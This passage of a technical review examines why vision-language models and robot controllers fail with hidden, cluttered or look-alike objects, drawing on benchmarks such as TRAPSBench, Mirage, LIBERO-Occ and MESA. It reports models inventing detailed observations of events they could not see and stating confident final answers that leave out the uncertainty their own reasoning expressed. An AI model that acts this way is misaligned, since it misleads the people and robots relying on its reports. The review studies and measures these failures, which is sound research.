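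Training for robotics didn't obviously solve the problem. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 answered 27 of 150 occlusion questions correctly, but Gemini 3.1 had got all 150 wrong, so the robotics model's score on the full test could be much higher.

To find where the failures arise, Maheshwari and colleagues examined 163 wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with a technique called activation patching. They ran the model normally and recorded the probability of its preferred answer. Then they replaced the patches showing a chosen object or region with random noise, which usually made that answer less likely. Finally they kept the noise but restored the original numbers at a single stage of the model. Recovery measures how much of the lost probability returns:

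recovery = (p_restored − p_noise) / (p_normal − p_noise)

In an invented example, if the probability is 0.70 normally, 0.20 with noise and 0.60 after restoration, recovery is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20), or 0.8. A high value means the restored stage contained the information the answer depended on.

Recovery was close to 1 throughout the encoder, fell to between 0.15 and 0.30 at the mergers, and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language model. The team concludes that spatial information becomes inaccessible when tokens merge.

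The experiment doesn't establish this. Restoring a late encoder block brought the answer back almost completely, and the restored information still had to pass through a merger to reach the language model, so the mergers must have preserved most of what the answer depended on. Qwen3-VL also has four parallel mergers, one main merger and three that take tokens from different depths of the encoder. Restoring one leaves noise in the others, which may account for much of the dip.

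All 163 answers were wrong, so recovery measures the return of a mistake. Patching can trace the information behind that mistake, but it can't show where the model lost the information needed for the right answer. The merger is a reasonable place to look for that loss, and the study gives a reason to test it in other ways.

Maheshwari and colleagues also measured attention, the weight the language model gives to each visual token as it produces the answer. The region at the right depth to contain the correct objects received less than 5%, while irrelevant parts of the picture received about 80%. They compare the 5% with a chance level of one third, which would be correct only if the three regions they defined were equally large. If the relevant region covers 5% of the picture, evenly spread attention would give it 5%.

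Covering the named object with noise affected the wrong answers more than covering the region behind it did. Few answers were affected by neither. So most of this model's mistakes about hidden objects depended on the picture, which the model misinterpreted.

### When the evidence is hidden

When a wall completely hides something, no model can report what is there. The useful response is to say that the picture doesn't settle the question, which is called abstention. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,404 pairs of simulated physics tests. In 202 of the pairs, both videos show the same event, such as a ball rolling towards a target, but in one of them an opaque object hides the outcome. The model gets the same question about both videos, such as whether the ball reaches the target. It should answer when the view is open and abstain when it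 is blocked.

In 500 of the other pairs, the question is unanswerable because the video stops before a chaotic event, such as a dice roll, has finished. The remaining 702 use the complete video but change the question to ask for a detail nobody could observe or to include a false premise, as in "What is the weight of the red color?"

Pramono and colleagues gave these tests to 16 VLMs, first with a prompt that didn't mention abstention and then with one that told the model to respond "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Three models, one of them also among the 16 tested, judged by majority vote whether each answer was an abstention. An answer that expressed doubt but committed to an outcome did not count. People checked every occlusion pair before the final evaluation, discarding 24 faulty ones and correcting 22.

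The table gives results for the 202 occlusion pairs, in percent. The last column shows how often models abstained when the outcome was in plain view.

| Model | Abstained, outcome hidden, no permission | Abstained, outcome hidden, with permission | Abstained, outcome visible, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1 | 75.7 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 14.4 | 37.3 | 4.5 |
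| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.8 | 82.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.8 | 84.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 10.7 | 82.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.3 | 74.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 3.8 | 69.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.2 | 45.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.7 | 58.4 | 35.8 |

Without being told they could abstain, the six Gemini versions abstained on 6.6% to 44.1% of the hidden outcomes and the five GPT-5 versions on 0.2% to 10.7%. When the outcome was visible, the GPT-5 versions got 75% to 82% right, about the same as the Gemini versions, so they were not worse at the physics. However, GPT-5 received separate still frames and Gemini received video, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

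Newer models were not always more cautious. Without permission to abstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two were nearly equal when they had permission. Similarly, in their virtual rooms, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave definite answers to most unanswerable questions, while the older GPT-4o did not. Reasoning tripled the abstention rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5 abstained slightly less with high reasoning than with none.

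To combine accuracy and caution, Pramono and colleagues use this score:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention when unanswerable − abstention when answerable)

A model scores zero if it always answers or always abstains. On the occlusion pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 80.0% without permission to abstain, and it abstained on 18.8% of hidden outcomes and 3.0% of visible ones. Its score was therefore 0.80 × (0.188 − 0.030), or about 0.13. With permission, its score rose to 0.63. Across all the tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score without permission, at 0.292.

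Adding one sentence to the prompt therefore has a large effect, perhaps partly because the original prompt discouraged abstention. It described the model as part of a robot, stressed accuracy and efficiency, and asked for a final answer, which may have led some models to give their best guess.

But when Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 failures from each of six models, drawn from all types of unanswerable test, 87% to 99% contained invented observations, so the answers didn't look like guesses. In one case, a wall completely hid an object's movement, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro described the object travelling left, touching a wall at 3.2 seconds and rebounding. A robot that received this description could not distinguish it from a real observation.

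Permission to abstain also leads models to abstain unnecessarily, and the share of abstentions that are unnecessary depends on how often questions are unanswerable. Suppose a robot asks 1,000 questions, of which 50 have hidden answers. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates, the model would abstain on about 42 of those 50 and about 63 of the other 950, so most of its abstentions would be unnecessary. These might do little harm, since the model's accuracy on visible outcomes didn't fall with permission (80.0% before and 81.0% after). The additional abstentions probably replaced answers that would have been wrong. Gemma 4 abstained on over a third of the visible outcomes, and its accuracy on them fell from 62.1% to 54.8%.

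### Doubt inside the model

The jump in abstention suggests that the models had already detected that something was missing. Pramono and colleagues looked for direct evidence in three open models, Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video. They checked whether probes could tell answerable tests from unanswerable ones using the language model's internal numbers.

A probe trained and tested on the same type of video was perfect from the first layer. This proves almost nothing, because a video with a wall looks different from one without, and a probe that detects the wall would do just as well as one that detects missing evidence.

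They therefore trained the probe on hidden outcomes and tested it on the other types, where there is no wall to reveal the answer. The table shows the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen unanswerable test above a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Tested on | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos that stop too early | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
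| Questions about unobservable details | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Questions with a false premise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

These values are somewhat too high because the team reports the best layer for each combination. But similar probes also worked, with values from 0.62 to 0.92, when the only unanswerable cases included were those the model had answered anyway. The internal numbers therefore held information about which cases were unanswerable that the model's answers didn't show.

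To test whether this signal influences the answer, Pramono and colleagues averaged the internal numbers for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, then subtracted the answerable average from the unanswerable one. Cohen and colleagues had used the same method to find their direction from real things to look-alikes. Adding the new direction to one layer of Qwen3-VL 8B, when the prompt permitted "I don't know", raised abstention on answerable questions from 11% to 54%. Subtracting it reduced abstention on unanswerable questions from 67% to 32%.

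Without permission, adding the direction to Qwen3-VL had almost no effect (0% to 1%), as though the prompt had blocked that kind of answer. This apparent block was weaker in Gemma (3% to 17%) and absent in LLaVA (13% to 50%).

This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the numbers changed the behaviour. It still doesn't prove that the direction represents missing evidence. The direction might represent a general tendency to hedge, which would also make a model abstain. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the signal transfers between very different sources of uncertainty. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can run such probes on GPT-5 or Gemini, so the only evidence for those models is how much permission changes their answers.

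In the sampled failures of models that reason before answering, 17% to 24% of the reasoning texts expressed uncertainty that the final answer left out. The rate was highest for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, which abstained on fewer hidden outcomes than the version without reasoning (9.9% against 13.5%). CAPTURE found that Qwen2-VL was sometimes confident while making large errors on partly covered pictures, which may reflect the same problem.

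### Answers without a picture

If a model can describe a collision behind a wall, it must be drawing on something other than the video. In an extreme version of this test, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 questions that presupposed an image, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, without supplying one. On average, versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers often add to prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

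Such answers can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used picture and video tests, and four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. That figure overstates the problem because guessing alone earns part of the score. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, about a third of GPT-5.1's normal score.

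The other 24 points must come from the wording of the questions, general knowledge or test questions that had leaked into the training data. The wording alone can be enough for a high score. After training on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray test, a small language model that couldn't process images beat both the leading VLMs and the average radiologist on new questions from the same test.

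GPT-5.1 also scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works differently when the question is worded as if there were an image, although they did not look inside the model to find out how. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their test, where models gave a location for a magazine that wasn't there because the question was worded as if it were.

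A false hint can outweigh the picture even when the model is given one. When Yu and colleagues added a sentence saying that a bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on yes/no questions about birds fell from 71.5% to 28.7%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 74.0% to 63.0%, probably because those questions listed the alternatives. By comparison, blurring photographs of aircraft cut the model's accuracy on yes/no questions from 89.6% to 71.0%.

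### Where the explanations agree and compete

Probes on aerial images, the look-alike direction in CLIP and the doubt signal in TRAPSBench all suggest that a model can contain information that is missing from its answers. In each case, researchers recovered some of this information without a better encoder, by training the model further, changing the captions or allowing it to abstain. When a VLM makes a mistake, it is therefore worth trying a different question before switching to another model.

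The merger explanation is harder to reconcile with this. If merging tokens removed everything about hidden objects, the layers after the merger should carry little or no signal that evidence was missing. Yet the TRAPSBench probes found that signal in those layers of Qwen3-VL 8B, a close relative of the model that Maheshwari and colleagues examined. Both accounts could be partly right if merging preserves the information that a wall is present but loses the exact order of several objects behind one another. Probing for which of two objects is in front, both before and after the merger, would test this directly, but neither study did so.

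Studies also disagree about how much models rely on prior expectation instead of the image. Asadi and colleagues found that models can answer many questions without any image, while Maheshwari and colleagues found that few wrong answers about hidden objects came from models failing to use the picture. The difference probably comes from the questions. A question about an X-ray often contains clues to the likely diagnosis, whereas "What becomes visible if the flower pot is removed?" gives almost no clue about what else is on the table, so the model has to use the picture to name anything plausible.

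A half-hidden toy car falls between these cases, because the picture shows a real object but the model may name it partly from expectation. TRAPSBench asked about events rather than object names, and its hidden outcomes could not be seen at all. None of these four studies tested whether a VLM registers internally that the visible half of a car fits both "car" and "toy car", or whether it would express that doubt in its answer if allowed to.

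## Robot trials with hidden targets and clutter

A robot fetching a toy car from behind a cereal box must find the car, reach it and grip it, and a cluttered table makes all of this harder. The box hides part of the car from the camera, and the robot could pick up another object by mistake. The box may also block the gripper, even if the robot has located the car.

These three effects all influence the success rate in a cluttered scene, so a low rate is weak evidence of poor recognition. Some researchers have separated the effects by changing only one. For example, painting the distractors out of the camera image keeps the robot from seeing them as possible targets but leaves them on the table as obstacles.

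### A thousand surrounded targets

Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested five robot controllers in simulated homes. In the main task, which has 1,000 scenes, software moves loose objects close around a target, and the robot has about 20 seconds to lift the target. In another 1,000 scenes the objects lie on top of the target, and in 500 the target is in a closed drawer.

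Four of the controllers are VLAs. The fifth, DreamZero, is a "world action model", which predicts how the scene will look as well as how the robot should move. None had been trained on the test scenes. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Controller | Target surrounded | Target covered | Target in a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 8.2 | 6.9 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 14.1 | 11.3 | 0 |
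| MolmoAct2 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 0 |
| DreamZero | 18.0 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Planner with full knowledge of the scene | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The planner scores 100% because Guru and colleagues kept only scenes in which it had succeeded. Its score shows that every scene has a solution, but doesn't measure how good planners are in general. The planner had no collision avoidance and sometimes knocked objects over on its way to the target, so obstacles alone didn't make these tasks impossible.

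Success fell almost steadily as the number of objects near the target rose. With five or more, every controller succeeded less than half as often as with none. To find out why, the team labelled 611 recordings of π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2, covering about 200 of the scenes. When more than one object was near the target, going for the wrong object became a dominant failure, and the increase in this failure accounted for almost all of the drop in success. Only 26 of the 611 attempts failed because the robot went for the right object and hit another on the way.

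This suggests that choosing the wrong object matters much more than obstruction, although the label "wrong object" covers any attempt in which the gripper went to another object and touched it, even without gripping it. A badly aimed reach that would touch nothing on a sparse table may touch a neighbouring object on a crowded one and be counted as a wrong choice. The label also doesn't show why the robot reached for, say, a mug, which might be because the mug resembles the target or because the target is too well hidden to find.

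In a separate task, the target is completely hidden. A ball is visible on a surface until two upside-down mugs drop, one of them over the ball. The robot must then lift that mug. No controller succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. None of them uses earlier images, so they had no information about which mug covered the ball.

Guru and colleagues therefore had a VLM, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, point to the target mug and a separate program grip it. This succeeded in 28.2% of scenes, compared with 17.3% when the program gripped a mug at random. A random choice is right half the time, so the program must lift about 35% of the mugs it tries. At that rate, succeeding in 28.2% of scenes implies that the VLM pointed to the right mug about four times in five and that most failures came from the grip.

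The team also compared results on the simulated main task with 295 attempts by real robots in medium to heavy clutter. The five controllers ranked in the same order in both, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of r = 0.79, but that figure is very imprecise with only five controllers. The simulation is probably a good guide to which controller is better, though real success rates could be quite different from simulated ones.

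### Erasing the distractors from the picture

Removing distractors only from the robot's view is a cleaner way to measure their effect. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, using a simulated arm that had to put a spoon on a towel. One program located the spoon, the towel and the distractors, and another replaced the distractors with plausible background before the picture reached the VLA.

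With 18 distractors that resembled the spoon, such as forks and spatulas, π0 succeeded in 43.0% of 200 attempts on the original pictures and 77.5% on the edited ones. The arm could still hit any of the 18 distractors, so the 34.5-point gain must come from the change in the picture. The edited picture had only one piece of cutlery left in it, so π0 no longer had to tell the spoon from similar objects.

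Erasing distractors doesn't always help. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, the VLAs performed slightly better with a moderate number of distractors, and erasing them made performance worse. Song and colleagues suggest that the VLAs had trained on pictures full of objects, so a moderately cluttered table resembled those pictures more than an empty one did.

Liao, Holladay and colleagues (2026), in *LENS*, added copies of the target, a bowl, to simulated scenes, and π0.5's success rate fell from 85% to 50%. When GPT-4o chose which objects were irrelevant and software erased them from the picture, the rate rose to 69%, recovering a little over half of the loss. The remaining 16-point loss could come from obstruction, flaws in the edited pictures or mistakes by GPT-4o. On a real arm that had to pick out one of six plush fruits, erasing the others raised π0.5's successes from 2 in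 40 attempts to 18 in 40.

Taking the objects off the table also helps, though the reason is less clear. In *StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026), a VLM chose the objects likely to cause trouble, and a real arm put them in a bin before the VLA started. The success rate rose by an average of 40 percentage points across two VLAs and three tasks. Removing an object can uncover the target, eliminate a wrong candidate and clear a path, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

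### Hiding the target and little else

*LIBERO-Occ* best isolates the effect of hiding. It adds an object to simulated scenes from LIBERO, a standard set of robot tasks, placing it between the camera and something the robot needs to see. It scores severity by the occlusion rate that O-Bench also uses, (A_full − A_visible) / A_full, where A_full is the target's area in the image without the added object and A_visible is the area still visible once the object is added.

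The added object can't be a kind that could be confused with the objects in the task, which limits the effect of extra candidate targets. The researchers also replayed a successful demonstration in each new scene and kept the scene only if the same movements still worked, so every scene has an unobstructed path.

Of the 2,000 scenes, 900 hide the object to be moved, 750 hide the place where it should go, and 350 hide both. The VLAs received only the front camera's image. The table gives their success rates in percent.

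| Controller | Original scenes | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden | All hidden scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 28.9 | 67.5 | 13.4 | 40.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8 | 35.2 | 77.9 | 16.6 | 48.0 |
| π0 | 89.3 | 40.8 | 70.8 | 25.1 | 49.3 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 29.8 | 67.9 | 9.7 | 40.6 |
| UniVLA | 88.3 | 47.8 | 81.9 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| Viewpoint imagination | 90.8 | 54.7 | 91.3 | 35.4 | 65.1 |

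Hiding the target object lowers the success rate much more than hiding its destination. This makes sense because a gripper that closes two centimetres from a bottle misses it, while a bottle put down two centimetres off-centre may still land on the plate. The original VLAs' ranking when everything is visible is also a poor predictor of their ranking when objects are hidden. OpenVLA-OFT did best with everything visible, but it lost almost half of its success rate when objects were hidden and finished well behind UniVLA.

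Success generally fell as more of the target was hidden. Most VLAs' success rates dropped sharply between light and heavy occlusion in the group of tasks that vary the object, and several collapsed under heavy occlusion in the group that varies the goal. The names of the levels are misleading because they are relative to each group. "Light" means the least hidden quarter of the group's tasks and "heavy" the most hidden quarter, so in the group that varies the layout, a target can be almost 60% hidden and still count as light, and heavy begins at 89%.

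The strongest evidence that missing information causes these failures comes from tests with a second camera on the robot's wrist. Including its images raised success by 2 to 8 points in the original scenes and by 22 to 46 points in the occluded ones. The arm could still hit the added object, so much of the loss must have come from what the front camera couldn't see.

Viewpoint imagination, the last row of the table, tries to get some of this benefit without the second camera. The model first generates the picture that a wrist camera might take, then chooses its movements using both pictures:

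p(imagined view, action | front view, instruction) = p(imagined view | front view, instruction) × p(action | front view, imagined view, instruction)

The model is built on UniVLA and scores 8 points higher than UniVLA's 57.1% in the occluded scenes. With a real wrist picture it reaches 74.0%, so the imagined picture provides almost half the gain of a real one. The model produces the imagined picture by combining the visible part of the scene with what it has learned about similar scenes, which is a form of amodal completion and adds no new measurement. A robot that can move its camera has less need for such guesses. LIBERO-Occ reuses LIBERO's tasks and many of its objects, so the model's guesses are probably better there than they would be in an unfamiliar kitchen.

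Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on a real robot arm in *Mind-VLA*. During training, they bring the VLA's internal representations closer to a representation of the target's complete shape, which software has reconstructed in 3D. The reconstruction isn't needed after training. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical version using the geometry of the whole scene instead. Each controller tried to pick up a banana, pick up a potato and close a drawer, 30 times each, with nothing in front of the target and again with about 25% of it covered. The table gives average success rates in percent.

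| Controller | Nothing hidden | About 25% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mind-VLA | 67 | 54 |
| Same model, trained on whole-scene geometry | 57 | 28 |
| Seer | 45 | 22 |
| OpenVLA | 28 | 7 |

With part of the target covered, Mind-VLA beat its matched version by 26 points, too large a difference to attribute to chance with 90 attempts each. Its drop was also smaller (13 points against 29), but this is less certain because the 16-point difference between the drops has a margin of error of about 20 points with this number of attempts.

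These drops measure more than recognition. Ding and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the arm touched the covering object or the robot grasped the wrong object. A robot that recognised the banana but brushed against the cover would get the same score as one that picked up the potato.

### Objects in the gripper's way

Success rates can fall sharply when contact with a distractor counts as failure. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) tested VLAs in 6,000 simulated scenes with up to 12 distractors and reported success both with and without collisions. π0 succeeded in 71.1% of the original scenes and 47.0% of the cluttered ones. It touched a distractor in 84.0% of the cluttered scenes and succeeded without touching one in only 9.3%. About four in five of its successes in clutter therefore involved a collision, which may not matter with a can of beans but would with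 a full glass of water.

Rasouli and colleagues kept the distractors a minimum distance from the target and never let them hide more than half of it. They plotted success separately against the number of distractors and against the hidden share of the target. Success fell as the number of distractors rose to about five, then levelled off. It also fell steeply until about 20% of the target was hidden, then mostly levelled off. These curves don't fully separate the two effects, because a table with more distractors is also more likely to have one in front of the target.

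The study also gives success figures for scenes with and without occlusion. For π0 these are 12.4% and 34.6%, which add up to its overall 47.0%. They must therefore be shares of all scenes, not success rates within each type, so the gap between them partly reflects how many scenes of each type there were.

Failures are easier to trace when a robot system has separate components. In *TiPToP* (2026), a VLM locates the objects named in the instruction, while other programs estimate their shapes, propose grips and plan the movement. Its developers traced all 55 failures in 173 real trials. Bad grips caused 31, wrong shape estimates 13, the VLM 6 and the planner 5. The VLM therefore caused failures in about 3% of the trials, although these were general rearrangement tasks, not tests of hidden targets. In separate scenes with distractors, TiPToP succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts and π0.5 in 12.

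Guru and colleagues also ran TiPToP in their 1,000 scenes. It succeeded nearly twice as often as the best of the five controllers, but its success rate also fell considerably as clutter increased.

More recent systems can do much better on a real table. *CLARO* (2026) uses VLM agents to direct an arm and succeeded in 97.5% of attempts with up to seven well-spaced objects and 80.0% with eight or more packed closely together. The best competing system reached 70% and 50%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 18.0% in simulated homes, but robots that use VLMs clearly don't all have low success in clutter. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to the slanted camera view, which makes it harder to line up a grip.

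When an object blocks the gripper, the robot also has to decide whether to move that object first. *Obstruction reasoning for robotic grasping* (2025) reports that VLMs still have limited ability to work this out. *Calibrated Probabilistic Obstruction Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Grasping in Clutter* (Tran, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adds that VLMs' predictions about obstruction are miscalibrated, meaning their stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right. The system in that paper combines the VLM's estimate with depth measurements and predicted outlines of the hidden parts. It can then grasp the target, remove a blocking object or put off the decision.

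### Why different controllers fail in the same scenes

The controllers in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* have different designs, so it is surprising how often they succeed and fail together. If the successes of π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero were independent, the expected number of scenes that all three solve would be

expected joint successes = 1,000 × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where each p is one controller's success rate. Guru and colleagues give the result as 5.5. The rates in their own table give about 4.4, but the difference hardly matters, because all three controllers succeeded in 38 scenes. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed and expected numbers for all eight combinations of success and failure, puts the probability of such a mismatch under independence below 1 in 10⁵⁵.

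The VLAs that Rasouli and colleagues tested also tended to fail in the same scenes, though less strongly. π0, CogACT and SpatialVLA solved 47%, 48% and 24% of the scenes, and together they solved about 67%. If their successes had been independent, they would have solved about 79% together. Rasouli and colleagues instead emphasise that the VLAs succeeded in different scenes, as the three together did solve more than the best one alone.

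Guru and colleagues think the shared failures come mainly from shared training data. All five of their controllers were trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations. Claude Fable 5.1 counted the objects close to the target in 396 randomly chosen DROID recordings and found four or more in only about 17% of them. The count relies on a VLM, and VLMs do badly with cluttered images, but an error of one or two objects wouldn't change the finding that few recordings show much clutter near the target.

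The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody retrained these controllers on more cluttered scenes. Some targets are harder for any robot, for instance because they are small, slippery or far away, and this would make the controllers fail on the same targets whatever their training data. TiPToP was not trained on DROID, yet clutter affected it too.

Rasouli and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether cluttered training data helps, in an experiment on a real robot arm. They first trained π0 on 42 demonstrations of each of four skills, all without distractors. Adding 45 cluttered demonstrations per skill raised its success rate in cluttered scenes from 47% to 65% and lowered its collision rate from 38% to 27%. The clutter probably helped, but the additions also roughly doubled the number of demonstrations, and they didn't test adding 45 uncluttered ones instead.

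### VLMs as judges of the result

Guru and colleagues tested whether VLMs could recognise these failures. They showed each VLM eight frames from each of the 611 labelled recordings, plus a picture with a red box around the target, and asked which of five things had happened. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best average score, 51.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 with 51.2% and GPT-5.4 with 46.0%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 29%. The table shows how many recordings of each kind the two best models labelled correctly.

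| What happened | Recordings | Gemini 3.1 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched no object | 177 | 87 | 98 |
| Went for the wrong object | 157 | 126 | 104 |
| Went for the target but hit another object | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| Touched the target but failed to grip it | 159 | 22 | 98 |
| Picked up the target | 92 | 77 | 12 |

The two models have similar averages but make opposite errors. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 missed 80 of the 92 successes, so a robot that relied on it would often repeat a task it had already finished. Gemini 3.1 reported 193 successes, of which only 77 were real, so a robot that relied on it would often move on before finishing the task.

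A robot may only need to know whether it succeeded. When the models' answers are reduced to success or failure, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was right for 85.4% of the recordings and Gemini 3.1 for 78.6%. A program that always answered "failed" would have been right for 84.9%.

The judges seldom accepted a wrong object as a success. Gemini 3.1 did so in 10 of 157 cases and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in one. But the red box marked the target for them, whereas a robot checking its own work would usually have only the target's name.

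Eight frames spread over up to 20 seconds may also miss the moment when the gripper touches or drops something, which would explain some of the confusion between failed and successful grips. More thinking time did not help the Gemini models. These scores don't show how well the successor to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 would do.

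## Robot trials with look-alike objects

A robot sent to fetch a toy car may find a toy van next to it. Guru and colleagues attributed most of the harm from clutter to robots going for the wrong object, but they didn't choose the neighbouring objects to resemble the target. Other experiments deliberately used look-alikes.

### Adding one look-alike

In *Veo-Act*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired a mango with a potato or a yellow cube, a green pepper with a green cube, and a tomato with a red cube. A simulated arm with a jointed hand had to put one object of the pair, the target, into a container. Each scene had one version with the target alone and another with the look-alike close by, and the target was in the same position in both. The table gives successes in 30 attempts. "Right object first" means the hand reached the target before reaching any other object.

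| Controller | Right object first, target alone | Right object first, with look-alike | Task completed, target alone | Task completed, with look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 29 | 14 | 29 | 12 |
| VPP | 16 | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Veo-Act | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

π0.5 is the VLA that also appears in the clutter trials, and VPP is a controller built on a video model. Veo-Act combines π0.5 with Google's video generator Veo 3.1. The generator receives the first camera image and the instruction, and produces a video of the robot doing the task. A separate network converts the video into arm positions, and π0.5 takes over when the hand is about to touch something.

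π0.5 also does the gripping in Veo-Act, so its failures beside a look-alike must come mostly from moving to the wrong place rather than from poor gripping. The video plan largely solves this, but it takes almost a minute to prepare. The video generator also makes mistakes. In three simulated tests with distractors, Veo-Act failed in 28 of 90 attempts, and in eight of those failures the video showed or selected the wrong object.

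On a real arm with a look-alike present, Veo-Act completed 12 of 16 attempts and π0.5 completed 8, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Veo-Act went to the right object first 15 times and π0.5 did so 9 times, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference. The team did not test the real arm without the look-alike.

It is less clear that resemblance caused π0.5's errors. The team built its tests around situations in which π0.5 was prone to fail, and some of these did not involve resemblance. In one, the wrist camera could see a randomly chosen object but not the target. π0.5 completed 29 of 30 attempts with the target alone and 10 of 30 when the other object was present, a slightly larger drop than the look-alikes caused. In another, an object unlike the target stood in the hand's path, and completed attempts fell from 10 to 0. A clearer test would compare a look-alike with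 an unlike object, each placed in the same spot beside the same target.

### Counting completed wrong tasks

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested controllers on a much larger set of simulated tasks, such as putting a lemon on a plate. Each scene contains several objects and containers that would suit other tasks, so the picture alone doesn't show what the robot should do. The target is always in view at the start, so a hidden target can't explain a wrong initial choice.

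The simulator records whether the robot completed the right task and, if it didn't, whether it completed one of the other possible tasks in the scene. The language following rate combines the two:

L = S / (S + D)

S is the share of attempts in which the robot completed the right task, and D is the share in which it completed a wrong one instead. L is therefore the share of completed tasks that were the right ones. Wilcox and colleagues published S and L, from which D follows:

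D = S × (1 − L) / L

This works because they calculated L from all the attempts in a test together, instead of calculating it for each task and averaging the results.

The hardest test used kinds of object that were absent from the controllers' training on MESA. In the version for a two-armed robot, π0.5 had an S of 18.6% and an L of 28.7%, so its D is 18.6 × 0.713 / 0.287, or about 46%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general chat model from OpenAI, had an S of 52.4% and an L of 79.5%, so its D is about 14%. The table compares these results, in percent, with those on familiar tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

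| Controller | Objects | Right task (S) | Language following rate (L) | Wrong task (D) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Familiar | 68.7 | 92.9 | 5 | 26 |
| π0.5 | Unfamiliar | 18.6 | 28.7 | 46 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | Familiar | 47.0 | 87.7 | 7 | 46 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | Unfamiliar | 26.1 | 55.6 | 21 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Familiar | 41.2 | 73.2 | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Unfamiliar | 52.4 | 79.5 | 14 | 34 |

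With unfamiliar objects, π0.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each completed some task, not necessarily the one requested, in about two-thirds of attempts, but they differed in which task they completed. When told to put ginger on a cutting board, π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 50 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 9 of 10.

To save money, GPT-6.1 Sol had only 10 attempts at each task, while the other controllers had 50. Its figures for unfamiliar objects are based on 170 attempts, compared with 850 for π0.5. The 95% range for its language-following rate is 71% to 86%, still far above π0.5's 25% to 33%.

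π0.5 had trained on 6,833 demonstrations of the familiar tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no such training, received three small camera images and the positions of the arms, and sent one movement command at a time. A typical attempt took about 13 times as long as the robot's movements alone, so GPT-6.1 Sol could not control a real robot at normal speed.

π0.5 most likely declined because training on a limited set of robot tasks doesn't teach the names of other objects and may weaken what the underlying VLM had learned about them. The results for GR00T-N1.6, a VLA from Nvidia, fit this explanation. Its VLM stayed unchanged during training on MESA, and it had the best language following rate of the trained controllers on unfamiliar objects, although it was well behind π0.5 on familiar ones. But its VLM is also different from π0.5's, so the comparison doesn't prove that keeping the VLM unchanged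 made the difference.

D counts every wrong task, so none of these figures measures look-alike errors alone. In one published example, the instruction is to open a box, put an apple in it and close it. The simulator lists 17 wrong tasks for that scene, three of which involve a tomato, which looks like an apple. Others involve a squash, a bell pepper or a bottle of water, and two involve putting the apple in the wrong place. A robot that completed one of the 18 tasks at random would have a language following rate of about 6%, so even 28.7% probably reflects some use of the instruction.

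### Why abler robots make more visible mistakes

To complete a wrong task, a robot has to pick up the wrong object and put it somewhere. A clumsy robot that chooses the wrong object will usually drop it or miss it, and the simulator then records no task at all. Suppose a robot chooses the right object with probability p and completes whatever it starts with probability q. Then

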